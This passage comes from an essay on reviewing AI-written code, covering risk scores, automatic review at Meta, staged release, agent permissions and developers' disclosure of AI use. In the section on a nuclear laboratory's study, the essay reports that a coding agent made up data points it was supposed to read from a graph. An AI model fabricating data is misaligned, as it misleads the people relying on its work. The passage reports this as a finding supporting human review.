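Blocking a random 10% of changes would catch about 10% of incidents, so the LLM does four times better than chance. But it would block about 18,100 changes to catch 129 bad ones, so only about one in 140 blocked changes would be bad. That precision is far lower than the 33% that Horikawa and colleagues measured for an authorship detector on real commits. A wrong flag does less harm here, though, because it leads to another review or a delay rather than an accusation against the author.

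The score is more useful for clearing safe changes than for catching risky ones. The safer half of the test data contained only 35 of the 305 incidents, about one in every 2,600 changes, compared with one in 600 overall. Meta therefore used the score to relax its code freezes. Meta (2025) reports that during a major partner event in 2024, its engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, "with minimal production impact". The paper doesn't give the number of incidents.

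A risk score alone gives a change's author little to act on. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction*, highlighted the two blocks of each change that the model weighted most when scoring it. On changes that had caused outages, the highlights covered the faulty lines 53.85% of the time and made up 26.28% of the changed lines on average. The highlights would help a reviewer decide where to look first, but a reviewer who read only those blocks would miss the fault almost half the time.

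### More review for some changes and none for others

Meta has also tested whether the score improves review. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues ran a randomised trial on 15,794 changes in the riskiest 5%. For about half of them, the review tool assigned an extra reviewer who knew the code and warned authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk. Authors could clear the warning by getting that reviewer's approval or adding a plan for undoing the change safely, or they could give a reason and merge anyway.

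In the group with the extra reviewer, reviewers left 6.18% more comments, authors abandoned 13.09% more changes, and 9.56% more changes ended with a score below the high-risk threshold. The time from publishing a change to merging it rose by only 0.45%. Because the assignment was random, the new procedure very probably caused these differences. But the trial didn't measure incidents, and the model could give a change a lower score without the code being safer.

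Meta lets some low-risk changes through with no human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, the system Meta built for this because reviewers were falling behind. In a year, changes per developer had risen by 51%, mostly because of coding agents, and changes had roughly doubled in size.

RADAR first sorts changes by whether they came from a person or a bot. It excludes some code, including code subject to US financial reporting law. It then compares the risk score with a threshold, and an LLM reads the change. The LLM must classify every part of the change as a safe kind of edit, such as added logging or the removal of unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a human reviewer. Approved bot changes merge after a delay, during which a person can reject them.

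By default, a person's change must be among the 5% with the lowest risk scores to qualify. For an AI agent following a preset prompt, the limit is the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the prompt has a good safety record and Meta has put it on an approved list. To qualify at all, a prompt needs 60 days without an incident and few reverted changes. RADAR's limits therefore do depend on where a change came from, but they can be looser for a proven bot than for an engineer. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between human and AI changes is blurred, since people use AI in changes they submit under their own names.

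RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Meta's engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. RADAR selects low-risk changes, so these figures don't show that automatic review is safer than human review. A fair test would compare RADAR-reviewed changes with human-reviewed changes that had equally low risk scores. Still, the figures show that a large company can run such a system without an obvious rise in incidents.

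Other organisations are building similar models with much less data. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes one at Amazon's Prime Video, which uses 100 code reviews that engineers had identified as the causes of incidents. *DRS-OSS* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus, 2025) introduces a free tool for open-source projects, which scores each change from its message, code and size. A volunteer project rarely investigates its failures as thoroughly as Meta does, so it will have less reliable examples for adapting the tool.

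### Staged release and automatic rollback

Review happens before a change goes live, but a company can also limit the damage afterwards. In a staged release, engineers first install the new version on a single server, then on larger and larger groups of servers, as AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* explains. At each stage, monitoring software compares measurements such as the error rate with limits set in advance. If a measurement exceeds its limit, the software automatically restores the previous version.

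Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, learned the value of staged release from two outages. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its software releases went first to employees and then to growing percentages of customers, but configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds. On 18 November 2025, an automatic update to the system that identifies bots disrupted traffic for over two hours. On 5 December, a change to a security tool cut off 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Staged release could have contained both outages, whereas labelling AI-written code would have done little to prevent the November one, which began with a routine data update.

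In 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had extended staged release to configuration. It now sends updates to its least critical customers first and automatically restores the old version if their traffic suffers. It has also written rules based on lessons from past incidents. An AI reviewer checks all of Cloudflare's code against these rules, regardless of who or what wrote the code, and any possible violation requires additional human review.

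Staged release works best for faults that show up quickly and are easy to undo. Restoring the old program doesn't bring back customer records that a change deleted, and a hole in a login system may not show up in any measurement until someone exploits it. Changes that could cause faults like these still need careful review before release.

### Tests and proofs

Tests also work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code. A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. A formal proof goes further by showing that the code has some property for every possible input, for example that a transfer never creates money, and a program can check the proof.

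Both depend on someone having specified the right thing. If an agent misunderstands a task and writes the code and the tests, the code may pass tests that contain the same mistake. A risk-based rule can require an independent person to write or check the tests for critical code, so again no one has to establish whether AI wrote the code.

### Aviation, medical and nuclear software

Where software can kill people, it is standard practice to match scrutiny to the harm a failure could cause. In aviation, DO-178C defines five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, engineers choose the level through a safety assessment of the whole system before they apply the standard, and the level determines how rigorously they must develop and test the software. Someone other than the developer must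 check 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A and two of the 26 at Level D. In its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts the standard as one way to meet its rules, but not the only way.

IEC 62304 sorts medical device software into three classes, based on the worst situation a malfunction could lead to after allowing for safeguards outside the software. According to MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?*, class A software can't cause injury, class B software could cause a non-serious injury, and class C software could cause serious injury or death. The class determines how much verification, documentation and review the manufacturer must do. A second edition, which was still a draft in October 2026 according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), would replace the three classes with two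 levels.

These standards are a useful precedent, with two reservations. They classify whole systems and components, so even a small, harmless correction to a class C program has to follow the class C process. They also date from a time when people wrote nearly all code, so they don't show that regulators considered AI authorship and decided it was irrelevant.

Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) address that second point in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*. They applied NQA-1, the US nuclear industry's quality standard, to code written with AI agents. The researchers work at Idaho National Laboratory on TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion plant. NQA-1 sets about 150 requirements for software, with the strictest controls for software that matters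 for safety.

The laboratory's rules treat the person directing the work as the author, however much of the code an agent produced. NQA-1 requires someone other than the originator to verify the software. If the agent counted as the originator, the person who instructed it could also act as the independent verifier and approve their own work. Because the laboratory's rules treat that person as the author and don't let any AI agent act as the verifier, a second human has to check the software.

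The researchers tested these rules by having agents add two validation cases, which compare TMAP8's output with published experiments. One took about six hours, whereas an experienced contributor had needed four or five days for a comparable case. In the first, the agent left out a term describing how radiation damage heals, apparently because the source paper was ambiguous about it. The model then overestimated the trapped tritium. Human review and extensive testing found the mistake, but automated checks alone did not. In the second, the agent made up some of the data points it was supposed to read off a graph. Both mistakes looked plausible, which supports requiring independent human review of important code, though two cases can't show how often such mistakes occur.

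Bhave and colleagues still base some rules on authorship. They require every commit to include a session log and a record of how much AI contributed and how, and they want more review when AI is more involved. Their paper supports the argument about responsibility more strongly than the claim that authorship doesn't matter.

### Three changes under both kinds of rule

Suppose a company receives three changes. AI wrote the first, a correction to the documentation, and the contributor labelled it as AI-written. An engineer wrote the second, a change to the login system, by hand. An AI agent wrote the third, a database migration (a script that restructures stored data), and nobody labelled it. The table compares a rule that sends AI-written changes to a senior engineer with one that chooses reviewers by the files changed.

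| Change | Authorship-based rule | Risk-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation fix, AI-written and labelled | Senior engineer | Ordinary review |
| Login change, human-written | Ordinary review | Two security reviewers |
| Database migration, AI-written and unlabelled | Ordinary review | Data platform team |

Under the authorship-based rule, a senior engineer reads the least dangerous of the three changes, and the other two get only an ordinary review. The rule intends an ordinary review for the login change, which is a problem only because a mistake there could let strangers into customers' accounts. The rule fails on the migration because the label is missing. A detector might help, but the most precise one in Horikawa and colleagues' main test caught only about half of agents' commits.

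The risk-based rule sends the login change and the migration to the right specialists because of the files they touch. It could miss the migration if that were a Python script and the company's list covered only `*.sql` files. Documentation can also cause harm, since an outdated wiki contributed to the AI-related incident that Amazon acknowledged.

These examples favour the risk-based rule, but others would not. Suppose an agent makes a subtle error in a file that nobody thought to put on the list, and the contributor labels the change as AI-written. Only the authorship-based rule would then bring in a senior engineer. How often that matters depends partly on whether AI-written code fails more often than human-written code.

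### What agent accounts may do

Some rules restrict what an agent can do through its own account. These rules depend on who is acting rather than who wrote the text, so the platform can enforce them by checking which account makes the request.

GitHub restricts its Copilot cloud agent in this way. The agent can upload changes to only one branch (a separate line of work in the repository). It can't mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. A human has to review and merge the work, and the person who asked for it can't give the required approval. That last rule resembles the separation between author and verifier in the nuclear paper.

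Administrators can relax some of these limits. By default, GitHub doesn't run a project's automated workflows on the agent's changes until a person approves it, because the workflows may have access to passwords or other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that removes this step. Since September, administrators have also been able to let Copilot's code reviewer, a separate feature, give approvals that count towards the required number. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), this is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A team could accept the AI's approval for documentation but not for login code, which combines a limit on the account with a judgement about risk.

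Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, using only evidence from that class. A hundred safe documentation fixes would not qualify an agent to run database migrations. Jarmak also warns that a system may still be able to carry out a change after a reviewer has rejected it, so a check has to be able to block the change.

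These limits don't apply to an agent that works through a developer's own account. A company can close much of that gap by applying the most important restrictions to everyone, as Amazon's cloud business did when it made peer review mandatory for production access after the Kiro outage.

### Errors that a risk score could miss

A risk score is based on past incidents, and AI may make kinds of mistakes that were rare in them. The training data in Abreu and colleagues' study ended in May 2023, before coding agents were in wide use, and the researchers warned that their models might become less accurate over time and need retraining. *KG-Commit* (2026) cites a 2018 study that also found that the kinds of changes that introduce bugs keep shifting.

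Some evidence suggests that agents' changes differ from human ones. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* compared 41 commits by the agent OpenHands with 58 human commits from the same projects. The agent's commits added a median of 52 lines and the human commits 28. The sample is small, but risk scores that increase with commit size might differ between agent and human commits.

Using the author's experience to predict risk may be a bigger problem. Meta's regression includes the number of changes an author has merged, presumably because experienced engineers make fewer mistakes. If an experienced engineer submits an agent's code after a quick look, the formula counts the engineer's experience in the change's favor, even though it had little to do with the code. The LLMs in the same study didn't have this problem because they were given only the title, test plan and code.

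Supporters could reply that a company can retrain the model without knowing who wrote each change, as long as it knows which changes caused incidents. But serious incidents are rare. A large organisation at Meta had 305 in three months, so a new kind of error might cause several outages before the model could learn to recognise it. Required reviewers and staged release would offer some protection in the meantime, because neither relies on learned patterns.

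To check whether the score is less accurate on AI-written code, however, the company would need to know which changes AI wrote. A sample with reliable tool records would be enough. So a company that ignores authorship when it assigns reviewers still has a reason to record it for some changes.

### Many small changes

A rule applied to each change separately may miss risk that builds up across thousands of changes. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports that GitHub recorded one billion commits in 2025 but was processing 275 million a week by early April 2026, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

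Suppose that two in every thousand changes cause an incident, roughly the rate Liu and colleagues give for Meta, and that low-risk changes are 50 times less likely to cause one. One in 25,000 low-risk changes would then cause an incident. A company that merged 25,000 low-risk changes a day would have about one incident a day from changes nobody had considered worth reading. If it merged 14 times as many, it would have about 14 incidents a day.

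One answer is to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each change. RADAR sets a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes for each preset prompt, and blocks prompts that have caused incidents. A company could also set a limit on incidents from unreviewed changes and tighten the risk threshold whenever incidents approached that limit.

Caps do less to limit gradual harm that never causes an incident, such as duplicated code or engineers losing touch with how a system works. Engineers learn about each other's code partly by reviewing it. Adams and colleagues found that the trade-off was still favourable for the changes RADAR handled, but warn that this may change as it handles more.

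### Splitting a change to avoid review

Developers may also split a change to stay under a threshold. If changes of more than 500 lines need a second reviewer, a developer can submit 900 lines as two changes of 450. When Meta's tool flags a large change, it recommends "incremental smaller changes", according to Liu and colleagues. This is often good advice, because people review small changes more carefully and can undo them more easily. Splitting a change can therefore reduce the risk or hide it, and the score alone doesn't show which.

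A rule based on a list of sensitive files is much harder to evade by splitting up a change. If a developer splits a login change into five pull requests, each one that touches an authentication file still needs two security reviews. For rules based on size, a company could add up an author's recent changes to the same code before applying the threshold. Authorship-based rules are easier to evade, because the developer only has to delete a commit trailer.

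### Purposes that still need authorship

Projects still need a record of authorship for copyright purposes and for tracing a flaw that recurs in one model's output. Assessing what a change might damage isn't enough for either purpose. An AI-written line in a minor feature, for example, can infringe copyright as easily as one in a payment system.

Advocates of risk-based rules can accept all this and still object to using the label to assign reviewers. A project could record AI use for legal and research purposes and choose reviewers based on the files a change touches. A missing label would then leave a gap in the records, but a dangerous migration would still get reviewed. Contributors would also have less reason to hide their use of AI if admitting it didn't bring extra scrutiny.

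Holding the submitter responsible also has limits. A person can reasonably be held responsible for an agent's code if they had the time and knowledge to check it and the power to refuse it. When a company expects someone to approve more code than they can read, making them responsible mostly determines who gets blamed. When RADAR merges a bot's change that nobody read, responsibility would have to lie with the people who approved the prompt and set the thresholds.

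## Whether developers report their AI use

Declared labels work only if developers add them, and developers can have a reason not to. Under the rule reported at Amazon, a junior engineer who said that AI had helped with a change would have had to wait for a senior colleague's approval, so they could have merged sooner by not mentioning it.

### When labelling pays

Let c be the cost to a developer of labelling a change, p the chance that someone discovers a missing label, and S the cost of the sanction that follows. A purely self-interested developer labels an AI-written change only if:

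c < p × S

Suppose a label leads to three hours of extra review, and a developer who omits it has a 5% chance of getting caught. The sanction would then have to outweigh 3 / 0.05 = 60 hours of the developer's work, or a week and a half full-time. The table compares this rule with a milder and a stricter one.

| What happens to a labelled change | Cost to the developer | Sanction needed if p is 5% | Sanction needed if p is 20% |
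|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1 minute | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Extra review | 3 hours | 60 hours | 15 hours |
| The project refuses it | 20 hours of lost work | 400 hours | 100 hours |

A developer who hid AI use in every change would get caught after about 20 changes on average, having saved about 60 hours of review. A reprimand would probably not outweigh that saving, though it would be enough to deter hiding where a label has no further consequences. Exclusion from the project might outweigh it, but only for people who value their place in the project at more than 60 hours of review. Long-standing contributors probably do, but someone who opened an account last week may not.

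Raising p is difficult because a detector's flag isn't proof of AI use. A project would usually need an admission, a tool record or a trace that the developer forgot to delete.

### Honesty, habit and defaults

Few developers are likely to make this calculation for each change. Many would dislike misleading their colleagues, and if they would accept h hours of extra work to avoid it, they label the change when c < p × S + h. If h is more than three, they will accept the extra review even if nobody checks. Others don't know the rule, as Jonathan Corbet found among contributors to the Linux kernel's documentation, and for them a reminder would probably achieve more than a heavier sanction.

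Tool defaults may matter more than any of this. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) draws on 7,786,771 commits from a 13-month period, all with the trailer that Claude Code adds by default. Many of the developers who made them may never have decided to disclose their AI use. When a tool adds no trailer, developers who give disclosure no thought leave their changes unlabelled.

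### Evidence that disclosure lowers people's standing

Developers who label code as AI-written may lose their colleagues' trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, report that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. Their 13 experiments covered tasks ranging from data analysis to creative writing. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell even when the disclosure mentioned only proofreading, and whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference. A company therefore couldn't prevent the loss of trust just by requiring everyone to disclose.

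Hiding AI use is also risky. The two researchers write in an article for the University of Arizona that trust falls even further if someone else exposes it later. In the model, exposure adds to S even if the employer imposes no formal sanction.

Few of those tasks resembled code review. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, summarise a code-review experiment that Gai and two co-authors ran at a large Chinese technology company. Participants reviewed identical code but received different descriptions of how the engineer had written it. They rated the engineer as 9% less competent when told that the engineer had used AI. Dataconomy (2025) reports that 1,026 people took part and that the average rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale.

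The penalty was larger for women, whose ratings fell by 0.83 points. If the groups were the same size, men's ratings fell by about 0.4. A disclosure rule would then lower a female engineer's rating about twice as much as a male colleague's, and give her a stronger reason to leave the label out.

Nearly all of the penalty came from reviewers who did not use AI. The ratings they gave fell by 0.46 standard deviations, while those from AI users fell by a negligible 0.02. Non-users were the majority at the company. SSTI, a US non-profit that works on innovation policy, reports that only 41% of the company's 28,696 software engineers tried its AI coding tool in the first year.

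### No detected penalty at Microsoft

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, did not find the same penalty at Microsoft, where almost everyone uses AI. In October and November 2025, 447 of the company's software engineers each reviewed four short pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied the supposed author's job title and one sentence in the commit message, which said either that AI had assisted with the code or that no AI had been used.

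The AI sentence lowered competence ratings by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a penalty of 0.130 to a bonus of 0.061. In the same units, the penalty at the Chinese company would be about 0.28, well outside that range. The AI sentence also had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or on the number of comments. Reviewers did, however, give the same code lower ratings when it supposedly came from a junior engineer.

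Reviewers' own use of AI could explain the difference between the two companies. If 59% of reviewers at the Chinese company did not use AI and applied a penalty of 0.46, and the rest applied a penalty of 0.02, the average would be 0.28, close to the 0.31 that Gai and colleagues measured. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants said they used AI to generate code. With the same two penalties, the average there would be 0.03, which the experiment could not have distinguished from zero.

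This explanation may be too simple. AI users at the Chinese company had chosen a tool that most of their colleagues ignored, so they were probably keener on AI tools than the average Microsoft engineer. Schilke and Reimann found that people who favour technology also trusted disclosers less, though the effect was smaller. They measured general trust rather than an engineer's competence, so the two results don't directly conflict.

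The Microsoft result also has several limits. The researchers did not check whether each participant had noticed the sentence about AI. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the sentence said the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 when it said the author had not, so at least some people noticed. If fewer than about 46% of participants noticed, the data would not rule out a penalty among them as large as the one at the Chinese company. Both versions of the message said whether the author had used AI, whereas a reviewer normally compares a labelled change with an unlabelled one. The researchers kept the authors' gender ambiguous, so they couldn't test whether any penalty is larger for women. Four of the seven researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

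The wording of the label may also affect how reviewers react. The sentence at Microsoft described AI as an assistant, and reviewers might respond differently to a note that an agent wrote the whole change. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI models review 150 conference papers, changing only the statement on AI use. None of the models gave significantly lower ratings when the statement disclosed help with writing, code or research, but all six gave lower ratings on average when it said AI had done everything. Human reviewers of code may behave differently.

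An experiment at several companies with different levels of AI use could settle much of this. It would need to check that reviewers had read the label, include changes with no statement about AI use, and vary the author's gender and the amount of work the label attributed to AI. Until then, the evidence suggests that a label does the developer little harm where most reviewers use AI, and more where they don't. Maintainers of a project that distrusts AI may well resemble the non-users at the Chinese company.

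### How many changes carry a label

*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) analysed 14,300 GitHub commits from 2023 to 2025. It reports that 95.2% involved AI but only 29.5% explicitly credited it, and concludes that developers are strategic about what they disclose.

Kraishan's figure of 29.5% is the share of commits mentioning AI that also credit it with work, so it doesn't show how many AI-written commits are labeled. Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools, so nearly all of them were bound to mention one, and the search missed developers who used AI without mentioning it. In 64.8% of the sample, the message mentioned a tool without crediting it with any work. For example, a developer could write "add Copilot support" after adding that feature entirely by hand.

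Of the commits that mentioned Claude, 80.5% explicitly credited it, compared with 9.0% of those that mentioned Copilot. Kraishan attributes this to different cultures among the tools' users, but a simpler explanation is that Claude Code automatically adds a credit line to commit messages. The share of explicit credits also rose from 6.0% in July 2025 to 58.9% in September, and a change in tools could more easily cause such a fast rise than a change in developers' attitudes.

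Commits that explicitly credited AI also received 21% more comments on average than those that only mentioned it (3.68 compared with 3.05). This is weak evidence that labels attract scrutiny, because the two groups contain different kinds of work, such as code generated by Claude in the first and added support for Copilot in the second.

Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, used a better denominator by counting AI disclosures among all pull requests in 19 projects. Eleven of the projects make quantum computing software, and eight are widely used Python libraries for other scientific work. From January to September 2026, the median share of pull requests with an AI disclosure was 0.43% for the quantum projects and 4.56% for the others. For commits, the medians were 0.57% and 1.54%.

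Project rules may explain part of the gap. All eight other scientific projects have a pull request template with a question about AI use, while only three of the quantum projects do. But the rates varied more within each group than between groups. One person can also largely determine a project's rate. In one project, half of the commits in 2026 carried a disclosure, and one maintainer wrote 1,107 of the 1,145 commits with a disclosure.

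### Why a disclosure rate is not an underreporting rate

If nobody adds a false label, the disclosure rate is the product of two unknown numbers:

disclosure rate = AI share × share of AI-written changes with a label

A low rate could mean that developers rarely use AI or that they rarely report it. The table shows what the medians for pull requests would imply under different AI shares.

| Actual AI share | Share labelled if the disclosure rate is 4.56% | Share labelled if it is 0.43% |
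|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 9% |
| 20% | 23% | 2% |
| 50% | 9% | 1% |

At a rate of 4.56%, a project's contributors could be almost perfectly honest or could be leaving out nine labels in ten.

Li and colleagues also report a survey in which 715 of 917 respondents (78%) said they used AI for quantum computing tasks. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.43% disclosure rate, because the survey counted people and the disclosure rate counts pull requests. If 78% of contributors used AI, but each in only one pull request out of 20, about 4% of pull requests would involve AI. The survey's tasks also included reading research papers and learning concepts, which no project expects contributors to disclose, and many respondents may never have contributed to the 11 projects. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that many labels are missing, but the figures can't be used to estimate how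 many.

### Comparing labels with other evidence

To measure underreporting, researchers need independent evidence of how developers wrote the same changes. Hora and Robbes called in May 2026 for research on how often disclosures appear in issues, pull requests and commits. No published study yet seems to compare the labels of ordinary professional developers with their tool records, though a few projects offer partial comparisons.

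In one case, the true AI share is known. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project that used language models to turn a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. AI generated all 2,778 commits. Agents made 464 of them from their own accounts, and another 324 named an agent as co-author, so only 788 commits (28.4%) showed any sign of AI. The other 1,990 looked human-written in Git. The researchers had no reason to hide their AI use, since the point of the project was that AI did the work. Early on, agents running on the researchers' computers committed under the owner's name without naming an agent as co-author. A missing label is therefore poor evidence of dishonesty, and even developers who are willing to disclose AI use may leave commits unlabeled if their tools don't add a label by default.

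*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found configuration files for Claude in 21,078 projects in April 2026, and 63.6% of those projects also had commits that showed signs of Claude. In the rest, developers may have turned off the trailer that credits Claude in commit messages, or they may have added the files but hardly used the agent.

Parreira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution*, studied a master's course that required students to disclose AI use. In autumn 2025, 66% of the 60 active student repositories named an AI tool in their documentation, but only 42% credited AI with a specific piece of work. No commits had an agent's trailer. The 66% may overstate disclosure, because some students built AI models into their devices and would have named them for that reason. In earlier interviews with the 2023 class, every group said it had used AI,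 mostly beyond what it had disclosed, and only 36% of that year's repositories named a tool. Students face different incentives from employees, but in this course much of the AI use went unreported despite the disclosure rule.

Labels may also understate how much AI did. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) notes that, in a small sample of researchers who disclosed AI use, around 80% reported proofreading or editing and about 3.5% reported generating text. The gap was much smaller in a publisher's survey, where 28% of researchers had used AI for editing and 8% for drafting. Researchers apparently disclose the uses that colleagues are least likely to object to. If developers do the same, a change labeled as using AI only for tests may sometimes contain other AI-written code.

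An anonymous survey could ask developers directly whether they hide their AI use, but people may not admit to breaking a rule even anonymously. A list experiment gives them more protection. One group sees a list of harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. A second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I have submitted AI-written code without the required label." If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of people have done it, although nobody has revealed their own answer. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used a version with two lists to study AI use among paid survey participants in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, and asked a separate group directly for comparison.

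The method needs many respondents. With 1,000 in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. A large company could survey enough people, but an open-source project with 50 contributors is too small.

### When employers reward AI use

The model assumes that a label disadvantages the developer. But where managers expect staff to use AI, a label can be an advantage, and developers may report more AI use than the work required.

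Amazon managers set a target for more than 80% of developers to use AI each week and ranked staff by how many tokens they used, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that employees ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking.

In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes similar behaviour elsewhere. A Microsoft engineer told him that the company tracked token use and the percentage of code written by AI. The engineer worried about seeming to use AI too little, so they asked it questions that the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes they planned to throw away. Salesforce showed developers the minimum they were expected to spend on AI, and some met it by asking for software unrelated to their jobs. Meta's ranking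 covered more than 85,000 employees before the company took it down.

These accounts come from a few unnamed employees. Most describe wasted tokens, and none describes a developer who labelled hand-written code as AI-written. A prototype that nobody commits doesn't affect the AI share of the codebase. The Microsoft engineer also used the agent for work they could have done faster by hand. A label on that work would be accurate, but the AI share would partly reflect pressure from managers. A company that rewarded a high share of labelled code would give developers a reason to add false labels, with little risk of being caught, since disproving a false label is as hard as proving that one is missing. Software can also add false labels, as VS Code did when it credited Copilot with people's work.

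A company could therefore have both over-reporting and under-reporting. Developers under pressure to use AI might overstate their use on routine changes, but leave the label off an important change to avoid a senior review. These errors could cancel out in the company's total even though many individual labels were wrong.

### Rules that make honest labels cheap

The most effective step is probably to stop the label from triggering extra work. If a company assigns reviewers based on which files a change modifies, c falls from three hours to about a minute, and the sanction needed at a 5% chance of detection falls from 60 hours to 20 minutes. The company loses the automatic extra review of AI-written changes, but many of those changes would have escaped it anyway if developers were hiding their AI use.

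Some projects try other ways to make contributors more willing to disclose AI use. Yang and colleagues found that many projects with a disclosure requirement also promise not to police tools, because contributors may fear being treated differently. That promise is hard to keep if reviewers are meant to act on the disclosure. Spec Kit, for example, asks for disclosure so that maintainers can decide "how much scrutiny to apply". Terraform, which sets up cloud infrastructure, offers an incentive instead. According to Hora and Robbes, it asks people who use an agent to say so in the pull request's title "for expedited processing". This encourages honesty only if contributors don't expect the faster processing to mean a quicker rejection.

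Coding tools should write the label by default, so that busy or forgetful developers still comply. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that agents record their involvement in a form that survives edits and squashed commits, such as signed metadata. Developers should be able to correct the label before committing.

If a project requires an answer on every change, as PicoClaw does, an automated check can reject any pull request that leaves the question blank, although it can't verify the answer. Experience at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, suggests that requiring an answer helps. Authors already had to disclose AI use in 2026, and 64% of submissions included a statement. For 2027 the organisers made a section on AI use mandatory. Leysen and colleagues read 160 of the new submissions and found none in which the authors claimed to have used no AI. More authors may have used AI that year,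 and some probably understated how much, but a required section is much harder to overlook than a general rule.

Contributors who forget to label their AI use should be able to add the label later without a penalty. Otherwise, someone who notices the omission after merging faces a certain penalty for reporting it and only a small chance of one for staying silent.

A company could then check a random sample of changes against its tool records. If it checked 30% of them and the records were complete, a sanction equivalent to more than 10 hours of work would be enough to make accepting a three-hour review a better choice than hiding AI use. Open-source projects usually have no such records, so their best option is to ensure that labeling a change creates little extra work for the developer, which is impossible under a ban on AI-written code.

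## Whether knowing that AI wrote a change helps reviewers

Extra review for AI-written changes makes sense if those changes fail more often than others, or if reviewers catch more faults when they know that AI wrote the code. Either could be true without the other, since a label might not help reviewers find the faults in worse code, and it might make them more careful even with code that is as good as a person's.

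### Whether AI-written changes fail more often

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024, when almost none of its code was AI-written, to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, though the researchers don't know how it decides which to label. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly.

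If AI-written changes failed 1.5 times as often as human-written ones, raising AI's share of changes from zero to 90% would raise the overall failure rate by 45% (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.45). The share of changes that were reverted stayed flat, which counts against a gap that large, but the increase in bug fixes counts in favor of one. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, so the share that fixed bugs rose by about 44%. Those fixes may have repaired faults that AI introduced, or old ones that nobody had found time for. Without the company's bug tracker, the researchers couldn't tell which. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower harm.

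The revert figures also can't show whether AI-written changes did better than others, because the researchers counted pull requests that undo earlier changes, not pull requests that someone later undid. The two totals should be similar across a whole company. But the finding that labelled pull requests were less likely to be reverts only shows how developers make reverts, not which changes they undo.

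Open-source studies comparing AI-written and human-written changes have mixed results. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, 32% less often than human commits. They reverted 1.38% of commits by another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often than human commits. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bugs to the merged pull requests that introduced them, and reports that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to be the source. The researchers found the bugs by searching commit messages for words such as "fix", "fail" and "broken". This test is loose because many commits with such words may have been unrelated to a fault in the product. In the first study, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits contained bug-fix keywords.

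Some faults stay in the code without anyone reverting or fixing them. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) looks for these by running analysis tools on AI-written commits and checking whether each flaw the commits introduced is still in the latest version. He et al. cite it as evidence that AI-generated code adds technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. Human-written code adds technical debt too, so this count is weak evidence about AI in particular without the same count for human commits.

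### What distorts the comparisons

The "human" group in most of these studies probably includes AI-written changes that nobody labelled. If a fraction m of that group is really AI-written, and AI-written changes fail r times as often as human ones, the study will find a ratio of:

observed ratio = r / (1 − m + m × r)

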